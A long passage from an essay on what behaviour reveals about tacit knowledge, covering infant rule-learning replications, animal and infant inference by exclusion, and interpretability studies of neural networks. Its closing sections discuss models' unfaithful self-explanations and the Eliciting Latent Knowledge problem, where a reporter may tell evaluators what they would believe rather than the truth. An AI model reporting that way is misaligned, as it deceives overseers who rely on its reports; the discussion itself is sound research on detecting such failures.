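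The evidence on transfer is also inconsistent. Scott and Dienes found that people could apply what they had learned to a new kind of material only when they said they were choosing at random. *Bidirectional Transfer between Metaphorical Related Domains* used words and meanings instead of an artificial grammar, and found that transfer was best when people reported intuitions. The difference in materials may explain the difference in results, but the inconsistency is a reason not to assume that "guess" and "intuition" each refer to a single kind of knowledge.

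### "Ga ti ga" and "ga ti ti"

Babies can't say whether they are guessing, so experimenters rely on how long the babies look or listen. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of three-syllable strings. Some babies heard strings like "ga ti ga", in which the first syllable returns at the end (ABA), and others heard strings like "ga ti ti", in which the second syllable repeats (ABB). The babies then heard both patterns in new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". A light flashed to one side, and each string kept playing while the baby looked towards the light. Fifteen of the 16 babies listened longer to the pattern they hadn't heard in the first two minutes, by an average of 40%.

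The syllables were new, so the babies couldn't have relied on remembered pairs. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) describes two other explanations that the original researchers considered. In the first experiment, the consonants in the ABA strings happened to alternate between voiced sounds like "g" and unvoiced sounds like "t", so a baby could have learned that alternation instead. Marcus and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with different syllables, and again 15 of 16 babies preferred the new pattern. The other explanation was that babies had only noticed whether a syllable came twice in a row, which happens in ABB but not in ABA. The third experiment compared AAB with ABB, which both contain a repeated syllable in a row, and all 16 babies preferred the new pattern.

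These are good controls, because the effect would have disappeared if either rival explanation were right. The third experiment didn't exclude every account based on repetition, though, because a baby could also tell AAB from ABB by noticing whether the repetition came early or late. Some psychologists think that people and certain other animals are especially sensitive to repetition. Visser and colleagues cite a study that fits this view, in which newborns distinguished ABB from three different syllables (ABC) but didn't distinguish ABA from ABC.

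LouAnn Gerken's work shows that, even with such simple patterns, examples can fit more than one rule. *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2022) describes how she gave nine-month-olds only four strings to learn from. When the strings used different syllables throughout, such as "le di le" and "wi je wi", the babies extended the ABA pattern to new syllables. They didn't when every string had "di" in the middle, perhaps because the rule "the middle syllable is 'di'" fitted the strings just as well.

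Marcus and colleagues concluded that babies learn rules with variables, as in algebra, where A can stand for any syllable. They claimed that a common type of neural network couldn't do this. Such a network learns which syllable tends to follow which, and training on "ga" and "ti" doesn't help it with "wo" and "fe". Other researchers soon built networks that did distinguish the patterns in new syllables. Seidenberg and Elman, for example, first trained theirs to detect whether a syllable was the same as the one before it. Marcus objected that they had put the rule in themselves, since something outside the network had to judge whether two syllables were the same to correct it during training. The networks showed that babies could in principle succeed without storing a rule about A and B, but not that babies learn as the networks do. The two sides were still arguing about it 20 years later.

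### The failure to replicate

All of them were trying to explain a result that now looks doubtful. Geambașu and colleagues repeated the second experiment with the original syllables and the same procedure, using 96 seven-month-olds in four Dutch laboratories. The babies looked for an average of 6.60 seconds when the pattern was new and 6.52 seconds when it was familiar. These results were about three times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, which is only moderate evidence. Two of the laboratories had technical faults, and the syllables contained English sounds that may have distracted Dutch babies from the pattern.

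Visser and colleagues ran a much larger study, published in September 2026. They replaced the synthetic syllables with natural ones whose sounds occur in many languages, and made sure that the A and B syllables in a string never shared a vowel or a consonant. Thirty laboratories tested 839 babies aged between five and twelve months, and the analysis included 650 of them. Again the babies showed no sign of distinguishing familiar from unfamiliar patterns. This time the data favoured the absence of an effect by about 30 to 1. The babies' age, the method of measuring their looking and the number of languages they heard at home made no difference.

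Only one of the 31 samples, a group of 15 babies, showed a significant effect, and we would expect one or two to pass the usual threshold by chance. The three original effects were between 0.76 and 1.19 standard deviations, and the researchers had calculated beforehand that a study of 400 babies would very probably detect an effect of just 0.1. The babies' looking times fell steadily from over seven seconds at the start of the test to about five at the end, so they weren't simply ignoring the experiment.

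Some feature of the original study may still have mattered. Only 19 babies in the new study matched the original group in age, language and method. They showed no effect, but 19 is too few to support a firm conclusion. One laboratory accidentally played the training strings for four minutes instead of two, and its 31 babies showed no learning either.

An earlier meta-analysis by Rabagliati and colleagues combined published and unpublished studies of rule learning and found an average effect of 0.25, with a larger one of about 0.4 for speech and other meaningful material. Geambașu and colleagues note that it also found signs of publication bias. If researchers were less likely to publish failures, the average is too high. The large new study is better evidence because its researchers committed to a method and an analysis before seeing any results.

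This doesn't show that babies can't learn rules, since a baby could notice the pattern and still find both kinds of string equally interesting. Marcus's babies preferred what was new while Gerken's preferred what was familiar, so in a mixed group these preferences could cancel out. Researchers in two follow-up projects are looking for signs of learning in babies' pupils and brain activity. For now, we have no good evidence from this task that seven-month-olds know "wo fe wo" is different from what they heard before. Until we do, there is no point in asking whether a rule or a network better explains how they know it.

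### Chrysippus's dog

The oldest example of this kind concerns an animal that rules out alternatives. Sextus Empiricus reports a story from the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus about a hunting dog that comes to a place where three roads meet. The dog sniffs two of the roads, finds no scent, and runs straight down the third without sniffing it. Chrysippus said that the dog in effect reasons as follows:

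1. The animal went this way, that way or the other way.
2. It didn't go this way.
3. It didn't go that way.
4. So it went the other way.

The dog doesn't need to know that arguments of this form are valid, since a rule of inference can be built in. But if it really deduces the conclusion, it must have the first premise, which contains "or", and the next two, which contain "not".

In 2009 Michael Rescorla offered a rival account in which no thought of the dog's contains either word. The dog has a mental map of the roads and gives each one a probability of being the road its prey took. Suppose that it starts with one third for each road, and that its nose misses a scent one time in ten but never detects one that isn't there. If the animal took the third road, the dog was certain to smell nothing on the first two. If the animal took the first road, the chance of smelling nothing there was only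 0.1, and the same goes for the second. So after two failures to find a scent, the probability of the third road is

1 / (1 + 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83.

A high probability that the prey took the remaining path is reason enough for the dog to start running. If the dog's nose never failed, that probability would be exactly 1, and deduction would give the same answer. Rescorla's account is unusually hard to test because perfect probabilistic and deductive reasoners will do the same thing when the evidence against the other options is conclusive.

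### Two cups and four cups

Experimenters have run similar tests with cups instead of roads. Josep Call (2004) hid food under one of two cups, then either showed apes that the other cup was empty or shook it so that it made no sound. Apes could then find the food. Children of 23 months pass tests like this, as do some monkeys, birds and dogs. But Jones and Call (2025) point out in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* that an animal could succeed just by avoiding the cup it knows to be empty and taking whatever is left.

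Call tested this rival explanation in a later experiment. He put food under one of two cups behind a barrier and left a third cup untouched on the table. He then removed one of the pair, showing what was under it, and let the ape choose between the remaining cup of the pair and the third cup. An ape that only avoids cups it has seen to be empty should have no preference. But when the removed cup was empty, apes preferred the remaining cup of the pair. When the removed cup had held the food, they chose at random, so they weren't simply drawn to the cup Call had handled.

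Shanti Mody and Susan Carey (2016) used four cups to rule out the same rival explanation in children. They hid one sticker in each of two pairs of cups, then showed the child that one cup was empty. The other cup in that pair had to contain a sticker, while each cup in the second pair had only an even chance of containing one. Three-year-olds chose the certain cup more often than chance, but younger children chose it only about half the time.

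Half is still more than the third we would expect if a child avoided the empty cup and picked at random from the other three. To explain this, Brian Leahy and Carey suggest that young children and apes don't consider alternative possibilities. They guess where each sticker is and treat the guess as a fact, correcting it if they see it was wrong. After being shown the empty cup, such a child believes she knows where both stickers are, so she has no reason to prefer either and picks the certain cup half the time.

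Someone who chooses cups in proportion to their probabilities will also pick the certain cup half the time, because that cup has a probability of 1 and the other two have 0.5 each.

Some experiments include trials in which the first cup turns out to contain the reward. That pair held only one reward, so the right choice is to switch to the other pair. Children don't do this reliably until they are about five. The table shows what each account predicts for both kinds of trial, assuming the subject remembers how the rewards were hidden. It also gives Engelmann and colleagues' results from chimpanzees.

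| | Stays with the pair after an empty cup | Switches pairs after a cup with a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids empty cups, otherwise random | 33% | 67% |
| Makes one guess per pair and corrects it | 50% | 100% |
| Chooses in proportion to probability | 50% | 100% |
| Chooses whatever is most probable | 100% | 100% |
| Eliminates alternatives by deduction | 100% | 100% |
| Engelmann's chimpanzees | 48% | 85% |

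The four-cup task separates avoidance from the other accounts, and its results count against the idea that these chimpanzees reliably eliminate alternatives. But the task can't distinguish guessing from choosing in proportion to probability. If an animal got everything right, the task also couldn't distinguish deduction from always choosing the most probable cup.

Jones and Call gave the standard version to gorillas, orangutans, bonobos and chimpanzees in a zoo. As a group, the apes stayed with the pair on about 40% of trials after an empty cup and switched on 69% after a cup with food, which was only slightly better than chance. In another version, where the ape uncovered the first cup itself, one orangutan and one gorilla did well. The orangutan switched pairs on 8% of trials after finding nothing and on 90% after finding food.

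The orangutan might have reasoned about the cups, or it might have followed a simple rule of switching pairs after finding food and staying after finding nothing. Jones and Call tried to exclude the second possibility by sometimes putting both pieces of food in the same pair, so that an ape that found food should stay there. The orangutan and the gorilla always chose the right pair first on these trials, but then sometimes switched away from it, as the simple rule would require. The rule doesn't explain the results of the group as a whole, though, because the apes did take some account of how the food had been hidden. When both kinds of trial were mixed together, the apes that had done well earlier no longer solved the original task. They may have been following a simple rule all along, or the mixture may have made the problem too hard to keep track of. Jones and Call conclude that this four-cup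 task is beyond great apes, but they don't think this proves that apes can't reason logically.

### Betting on a choice

A simpler task separates the accounts better. In Jones and Call (2024), *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, each chimpanzee chose one of two cups, one containing a grape. Before it could look inside, the experimenter offered it half a grape in exchange for the cup. The chimpanzees took the half grape on about 11% of trials when they had seen the grape go in, and on about 53% when a screen had hidden it. If chimpanzees treated a guess as a fact, as Leahy and Carey suppose, they should have been equally willing to trade in both cases.

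Perhaps the screen itself made the chimpanzees cautious, because they had learned that it often meant disappointment. So in the next experiment the researchers always used a screen and varied the number of cups behind it. The chimpanzees took the half grape about 11% of the time when there was one cup and about 37% of the time when there were two. This is hard to reconcile with Leahy and Carey's account, at least for chimpanzees, because the animals seem to have allowed for the possibility that they had chosen wrongly.

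The researchers then showed the chimpanzees what was under the cup they hadn't chosen, took that cup away, and offered the half grape. The results were unclear at first, when the half grape was put where the unchosen cup had been. When the researchers put it in a new position, the chimpanzees gave up their cup for the half grape on about 13% of trials if the unchosen cup had been empty and about 71% if it had contained the grape. Avoiding an empty cup can't explain this difference, since the unchosen cup was gone on both kinds of trial. The chimpanzees must have treated the contents of one cup as evidence about the other.

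This experiment ruled out avoidance as an explanation, and the three experiments together make it unlikely that chimpanzees act on a single guess. But Jones and Call acknowledge that this experiment doesn't rule out Rescorla's kind of explanation. If the other cup turns out to be empty, the probability that the chosen cup contains the grape rises from 0.5 to 1, and if the other cup turns out to contain the grape, it falls to 0. An animal that compares the expected amount of grape with half a grape will behave just as the chimpanzees did, without using a premise that contains "or".

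Making the evidence less certain, for example by letting a chimpanzee hear only a faint rattle, would not show whether it reasons by deduction or keeps track of probabilities. Even if it adjusted its bets to the quality of the sound, it could still be using deduction, since a person who reasons by deduction can also be unsure of a premise and so be less sure of the conclusion. The results would count only against the view that chimpanzees use deduction and ignore uncertainty, which nobody has to hold.

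Researchers have also begun to test apes on more than where food is. *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring when a hidden breadstick is intact or broken* (2026) concerns the state of an object the animal can't see, which makes it less likely that apes succeed only by learning to avoid certain places. Even so, according to the study's introduction, it is still debatable whether animals infer unobserved events the way people do.

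### Infants who eliminate alternatives

Even if three-year-olds are the youngest children to pass the four-cup task, much younger ones seem to eliminate alternatives when they only have to watch. In 2018 Nicolò Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues showed films to infants of 12 and 19 months. Two different objects with identical tops went behind a screen. A cup scooped one of them up, leaving only its top visible, so the infant couldn't tell which it was. Then the object left behind came into view, so the infant could infer which one was in the cup. When the film showed what was in the cup, infants looked longer if it was the wrong object.

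Their pupils also widened when they could first have worked out the answer. In *Seeing inferences* (2023), adults' pupils were also wider when a scene called for an inference by exclusion than when it didn't. However, they were also wider when people had to keep an unidentified object in mind than when they already knew what it was, although no conclusion could be drawn in either case. Wider pupils therefore suggest that the viewer is doing some mental work, but they don't show what kind.

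An infant who guesses would also pass the looking test. Suppose she guesses that the ball is in the cup. When she sees the ball outside the cup, she corrects her guess and is then surprised if the cup turns out to contain a ball. If she had guessed correctly, she would be surprised by the same outcome without having to change her guess. The extra work of correcting a wrong guess might also widen her pupils. The wagering experiments make guessing a less plausible explanation for chimpanzees, but infants might be different.

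A later paper, *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* (2020), reports that infants used their conclusion about a hidden object's identity to judge whether someone's action fitted what they already knew about that person. In the last of the four experiments, they also used it to work out which object the person preferred, and formed expectations about what she would do next. In terms of Stich's distinction between beliefs and isolated states, a conclusion that an infant can combine with what she knows about somebody's tastes is more like a belief than like the states that produce depth perception. But the infant's ability to combine the conclusion with other knowledge doesn't show that she reached it from a premise containing "or".

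A toddler who hears that the ball isn't in the bucket will look somewhere else, but she might have only a rule about avoiding places, whereas an adult can use "not" about anything. Finding the same procedure at work on different subjects would help show that the toddler's "not" is as general as the adult's. Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024), in *A Continuity in Logical Development*, therefore gave 36 toddlers problems about the meaning of a new word, facts about a person, and a race. In all three, the toddlers tended to look back at the alternative they had to reject, as if double-checking it.

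We would expect this shared pattern if a single process caused the toddlers' answers in every case, and a rule about avoiding places can't explain it. The pattern is less useful against Rescorla's account, which could apply to words and people as well as places. A toddler weighing probabilities would have just as good a reason to look again at the alternative before settling on an answer.

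## What a neural network's behaviour shows about what it knows

A toddler soon loses interest in an experiment, but a researcher can test a neural network millions of times and restore it to its original state after each test. If behaviour alone could show which premise a system relies on, neural networks should be the easiest systems to study.

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the total. One common function leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result goes to other units, and the last units give the network's output. During training, a program compares this output with the right answer for many examples and keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the errors. The designers choose which units to connect but not the weights, so they can't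 look up which rules the network follows, if it follows any.

To work out what a network knows from its behaviour, we have to make two inferences. Tests cover only some inputs, so we first have to infer how the network would respond to the rest. Its responses to all possible inputs make up its input-output function. Different mechanisms can compute the same function, just as different grammars can produce the same sentences, so we then have to infer which mechanism the network uses.

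### From the tests to the whole function

Suppose a network takes ten bits as input and outputs yes or no. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs. We test 1,000 of them, and the network outputs yes whenever the number of 1s is odd and no whenever it is even. These tests don't establish that the network distinguishes odd from even, because it could output either yes or no for each of the other 24 inputs. This means 2^24 functions, or about 16.8 million, fit every test, and only one of them is correct on all 24 untested inputs.

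We don't have to treat these functions as equally likely. If we picked the 1,000 inputs at random, a network that was wrong about two of the 1,024 would pass every test only about once in 1,900 times. But random tests are evidence only about the inputs we could have picked. If our equipment couldn't produce 24 of the inputs, the network could be wrong about all 24 and still pass. Most networks also have far too many possible inputs for us to test more than a tiny fraction. Even a 20-by-20 grid of black or white dots has about 10^120 versions.

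A high score can also mean that the test was easy. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only when the column is full. Someone who counted legal moves might credit the program with knowing where the discs are. Longer sequences of moves would show that it doesn't, because ten more discs in the same column may be legal in one position and impossible in another.

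### Two ways to add on a clock

If a meeting starts at ten o'clock and lasts three hours, it ends at one. This is modular addition, in which the numbers start again after reaching a limit. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to do it with the numbers 0 to 58. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of numbers to add, so we could test a network on all of them and know exactly which function it computes. We would still be uncertain how it computes that function, because the researchers found that networks with perfect scores on new sums used different methods.

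Each network gives a score to all 59 possible answers and picks the one with the highest score. Some networks use what the researchers call the Clock algorithm:

1. Place the numbers a and b on a circle, at the angles wa and wb. (Here w is 2πk/59 for some whole number k, which fixes the order of the numbers round the circle.)
2. Multiply the coordinates of the two points to find the point at the angle w(a + b). This relies on the formula cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine.
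3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

Others use the Pizza algorithm, which starts in the same way:

1. Place a and b on the circle.
2. Find the point halfway between them.
3. Work out which line through the centre of the circle this midpoint lies on, and pick the answer that belongs to that line.

An ordinary clock face shows why this works. On it, 8 and 6 add up to 2, and so do 9 and 5. The midpoint of each pair lies between the centre and 7. The numbers 12 and 2 also add up to 2, and their midpoint lies between the centre and 1, which is on the same line. So if the midpoint is anywhere on the line from 1 to 7 except the centre, the answer is 2. The method fails only for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 10 and 4. They also add up to 2, but their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines meet.

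With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, and their midpoints lie so near the centre that the network can easily pick the wrong line. The score for an answer c is therefore roughly |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. One Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when the researchers left it with a single circle, and 91.4% with three.

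*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) summarises the difference as the Clock adding angles and the Pizza adding vectors. Which one a network learns depends partly on its design. The Clock requires multiplication, which a component called attention makes easy. When Zhong and colleagues held attention constant, the network learned the Pizza.

Looking at the scores as well as the answers helped to tell the algorithms apart. In the Pizza network, the score of the right answer depended on how far apart a and b were, as the formula predicts. So the networks are behaviourally equivalent if we count only their answers as behaviour, but not if we also count the scores. Psychologists similarly use response times to learn more about people who all give the same answer.

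Researchers have since questioned whether these are two different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies, for example, that the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5 identify any whole number below 15, so only 8 leaves remainders of 2 and 3. In the networks, each group of units favours answers at roughly regular intervals, and together the groups single out one answer. The one-algorithm and two-algorithm descriptions could both be correct at different levels of detail. But the finer description matters for a claim that a network tacitly knows how to add angles, because only the Clock adds them.

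### Recovering the weights from the function

Mathematicians have proved that a network's function sometimes determines its weights, apart from changes to the weights that leave the function the same. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) describes two such changes. We can reorder the units in a layer if they keep their connections. And if a unit turns negative totals into zero, we can multiply its incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, 3 × max(0, 2x) is the same as 6 × max(0, x), where "max" means the larger of the two numbers in brackets.

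*Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) cites several theorems of this kind, including one from a paper called "For neural networks, function determines form". They apply only under certain conditions, such as that the units are of a particular type and that none is redundant. Without such conditions, networks can differ in more than trivial ways. Here are two small ones built from units that turn negative totals into zero:

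- max(0, x) − max(0, −x)
- max(0, x + 1) − max(0, −x − 1) − 1

Both simply return x, whatever x is, but we can't turn one into the other by reordering or rescaling the units.

The Clock and Pizza networks are not counterexamples to the theorems. Their scores differ, so they don't compute the same function in the sense the theorems require. The theorems also assume that we know the output for every possible numerical input, including fractions, not just for 3,481 pairs of whole numbers.

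So if we built the rule reader and the list reader as networks that met the conditions, they would have to respond differently to some input, perhaps a shape halfway between "b" and "d". Their behaviour could therefore distinguish them in principle, but we can't test infinitely many inputs, and we would need to know the outputs exactly.

Even if we could recover the weights, we would only have what a network's designers have from the start. Zhong and colleagues could read every weight in their networks and still had to work out that one network was using the Pizza algorithm. Similarly, we couldn't tell from a complete diagram of the connections in a speaker's brain whether she had a state for the "wanna" rule. We would still have to find out which patterns of activity carry information about sentences and which affect her verdicts.

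### A map of Manhattan

We can also ask whether a network's correct outputs rest on the premise we would expect. Vafa and colleagues tested this with routes through Manhattan. They wrote each route as a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions, and trained transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to predict the next direction. The models never saw the true street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, and another from 91 million random walks.

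Both models almost always chose a turn that was legal at the current intersection. For new pairs of places, the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. Someone with a map could work out these routes, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could find them without one. So we might conclude that the model tacitly knows the map.

The researchers then tested other consequences of having a map. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, any valid continuation of one should also be valid for the other. On a scale where the true map scores 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. They also introduced detours by sometimes replacing the model's choice with a random legal turn. The table shows the percentage of routes that remained valid.

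| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

They also tried to draw the map that the random-walk model's routes implied. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether a few random slips could have caused this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model made them, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the models were far from recovering the street map of New York.

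Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the model's internal activity, with at least 90% accuracy, when the taxi was there. When they edited this activity to represent the taxi at a different intersection, the model usually chose the correct turn for that intersection. They also examined 146 pairs of routes from the test, each pair ending at the same intersection. In every pair, the activity at the end of both routes represented the correct intersection. The model still went on to treat the routes differently in 94 of these pairs, so its behaviour alone would have suggested that it didn't recognise the intersection.

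Beckmann and colleagues argue that the model has a good map but sometimes fails to track its position on it. Training routes typically began nine moves from their destination, but the typical distance was 32 in the test used to draw the map. When the taxi had travelled a long way and was still far from its destination, the signal for its current position weakened, and signals for other intersections interfered with it. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of journeys without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate in a harsh version of the detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%.

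This resembles Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, which theorists can abuse by dismissing any inconvenient mistake as a slip. Beckmann and colleagues avoid this by explaining how the slips arise and preventing some of them. But more than a quarter of the detour journeys still failed, so their explanation is incomplete.

For the shortest-route model, by contrast, they could read the taxi's position that accurately at only 12.7% of intersections, and the model completed none of its journeys in the harsh detour test. It did have a kind of compass, a state that indicated the direction of the destination and affected which way it went. So a model that found the shortest route 97% of the time seems to have had only a poor map. A better map may be there in a form that the researchers' methods can't read, but the model's failure with detours makes this less likely.

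### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked a similar question about physics. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems that followed Newton's laws, to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. We can use this force to work out how the planet will move. But Kepler made accurate predictions decades before Newton by fitting ellipses to the planets' orbits, without calculating any forces. So the model may have succeeded without tacitly deducing the planets' motion from Newton's law.

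To find out whether the model relied on forces, the researchers trained it a little further (fine-tuned it) to predict the force on a planet. A model that already relied on forces should learn this from a few examples. But when the researchers gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on forces in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of which was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five left out distance. When the researchers gave the masses, positions and velocities directly to another model, the same search found the correct law.

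A heavy planet and a light one can follow nearly the same orbit, so the positions in the training data contain little information about a planet's mass. This makes the task harder than it looks, but it doesn't explain why three of the formulas left out distance.

A more serious difficulty is that the experiment tests whether the model can use Newton's law for a new purpose, but tacit premises may be isolated, as Stich thought stored rules of grammar would be. The model might use something equivalent to Newton's law to predict positions but be unable to use it to predict forces. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the model lacks a general belief about gravity than that it lacks a tacit premise about it.

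Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own code. At first, the codes for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than any others, so the model had to learn which intervals were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly calculate forces.

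Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers for the coordinates, and added noise during training so that small errors would do less damage. What a model learned then depended on how much of the orbit it was given. Models given a long stretch fitted an ellipse to it and continued the curve. Models given only the most recent positions developed internal representations of forces. This makes sense because two recent positions are enough to work out how fast the planet is moving and how strongly its sun is pulling it, but not enough to fit an ellipse by geometry alone. So a model may learn either Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces from the same kind of data, and we can't tell which from good predictions alone.

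A model may also rely on a weaker premise than the one we have in mind. Vafa and colleagues took a model trained on moves in the board game Othello and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board. It often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its mistaken board often matched those on the real one. Predicting legal moves doesn't require knowing where every piece is. However, the Manhattan random-walk model also represented intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways, and it still distinguished almost all of them. So a model that groups positions by their legal moves may still know more about them.

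### What a model says about itself

A language model's answer to a question about what it knows is one more piece of behaviour. It is evidence about a state inside the model only if that state helped to produce the answer.

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned language models on the distances between known cities and one city identified only by a code name. When later asked which city it was, a model could answer that it was Paris. Models trained only on the results of coin flips could say whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on the inputs and outputs of a function could say what the function was. The models were unreliable, though, especially when they were smaller or the hidden fact was complicated.

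Unlike a native speaker faced with "wanna", these models could state the fact that explained their training data, so their knowledge of it was explicit. But it isn't clear that they deduced it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar effect from learning a single list of numbers and adding it to a model's internal activity wherever the code name appeared. The paper tentatively suggests that the model already represents the relevant concept and that training connects the code name to it.

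If so, the model may never have inferred that the city was Paris by working through the distances one by one. But a single state helps produce both the distances it gives and the city's name, and this is the kind of shared cause Evans looked for in speakers. The model's answer is then good evidence of what it knows, but not of how it learned it.

Models can sometimes describe their own learned behaviours. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a study in which models learned certain behaviours without being told what they were learning, and could then describe them.

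We have more reason to doubt a model's explanation of how it reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the model estimated that the answer was near 92. Another part worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit was 5. Together these gave 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

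The school method is sound, and the model knows it explicitly, since it can state it. But if the tracing is right, the model didn't use it here. Similarly, Sam could have remembered Gladys's red ball but drew his conclusion without it. The model may have learned how people explain sums separately from how to do them, because it was trained on many explanations of addition written by people. The tracing could be mistaken, because the researchers replaced parts of the model with a simplified version that was easier to interpret.

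More recent studies have found that models' explanations of themselves are useful but not reliable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tried to predict a model's behaviour from an explanation of one of its answers. The model's own explanation helped more than one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. This was true for every family of models tested, including one that doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers. So models seem to have some information about themselves that other models lack. But an explanation can help us predict what a model will do without describing how it does it. For example, Claude's account of carrying the 1 would correctly lead us to expect 84 if we asked it to add 47 and 37.

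*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work, calls the idea that models have special access to their own internal states the "privileged access hypothesis". It cites a study that counts against the hypothesis. Models in the study guessed their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their outputs are, no more accurately than they guessed the temperature of other models.

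A better test is to change something inside the model and see whether its reports reflect the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers inserted the pattern of activity for a known concept into a model and asked it about its internal state. Sometimes the model reported the change and correctly named the concept. The researchers knew what they had inserted, so they could check the report against its cause, which we can't do when a model explains its answer in conversation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether further training can help models describe their internal processes.

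### Two reporters

We could try to train a model to report what it knows, but we would have to decide which reports to reward. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why this is difficult. They imagine a network that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after various actions. Some actions would interfere with the cameras, so the footage would look fine whatever had happened. In their main example, the cameras monitor a diamond, and we want a second program, the reporter, to use the network's internal activity to tell us whether the diamond is still there.

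A reporter trained on examples that people have labelled could learn to be a direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents, or a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe after watching the footage.

| | Diamond safe, footage shows it | Diamond stolen, footage shows the theft | Diamond stolen, footage shows it safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | "Safe" | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
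| Human simulator | "Safe" | "Stolen" | "Safe" |
| Label a person would give | "Safe" | "Stolen" | "Safe" |

If the training examples include only the first two situations, both reporters get them all right. Adding examples of the third would reward the human simulator, because people would label them wrongly. With the ten bits, we could have tested the other 24 inputs. Here, we can ask the reporter the question, but we can't tell whether its answer is correct.

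The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses proposals for solving the problem. One was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, since a human simulator might rely only on the footage. But a reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible given the footage, and then describe that situation. Its answers would depend on the predictor's state, but we couldn't learn from them what the state represented.

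Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove more generally that no method of training by feedback on behaviour alone can be certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback during training is always right. In one of their examples, developers train a system to answer questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The reports don't include sunshine, although the system may be able to infer it from the measurements. The developers can reward correct answers about the temperature, but they can't check answers about sunshine. A system that learns to give whatever answer its evaluators would judge correct can therefore earn just as much reward as one that honestly reports its best guess.

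The theorem shows that such training can't guarantee an honest system, not that it can never produce one. It also doesn't cover methods that choose between systems by looking at how they work inside. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method that still relies on feedback. Researchers vary the quality of a model's evaluator during training and tell the model how good it is, hoping that the model can later answer as if its evaluator were ideal. The model might then report everything it knows, or it might report what a slightly better-informed person would believe, and its answers in training could be the same either way.

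This assumes that the predictor knows the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks, and their caution seems justified. The predictor might deduce what the footage will show from the premises that someone has taken the diamond and covered the camera with a picture of it. Or it might only have learned that footage usually looks normal after such actions. In that case, even a perfect direct translator couldn't tell us about the theft.

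## Looking inside a neural network for what it knows

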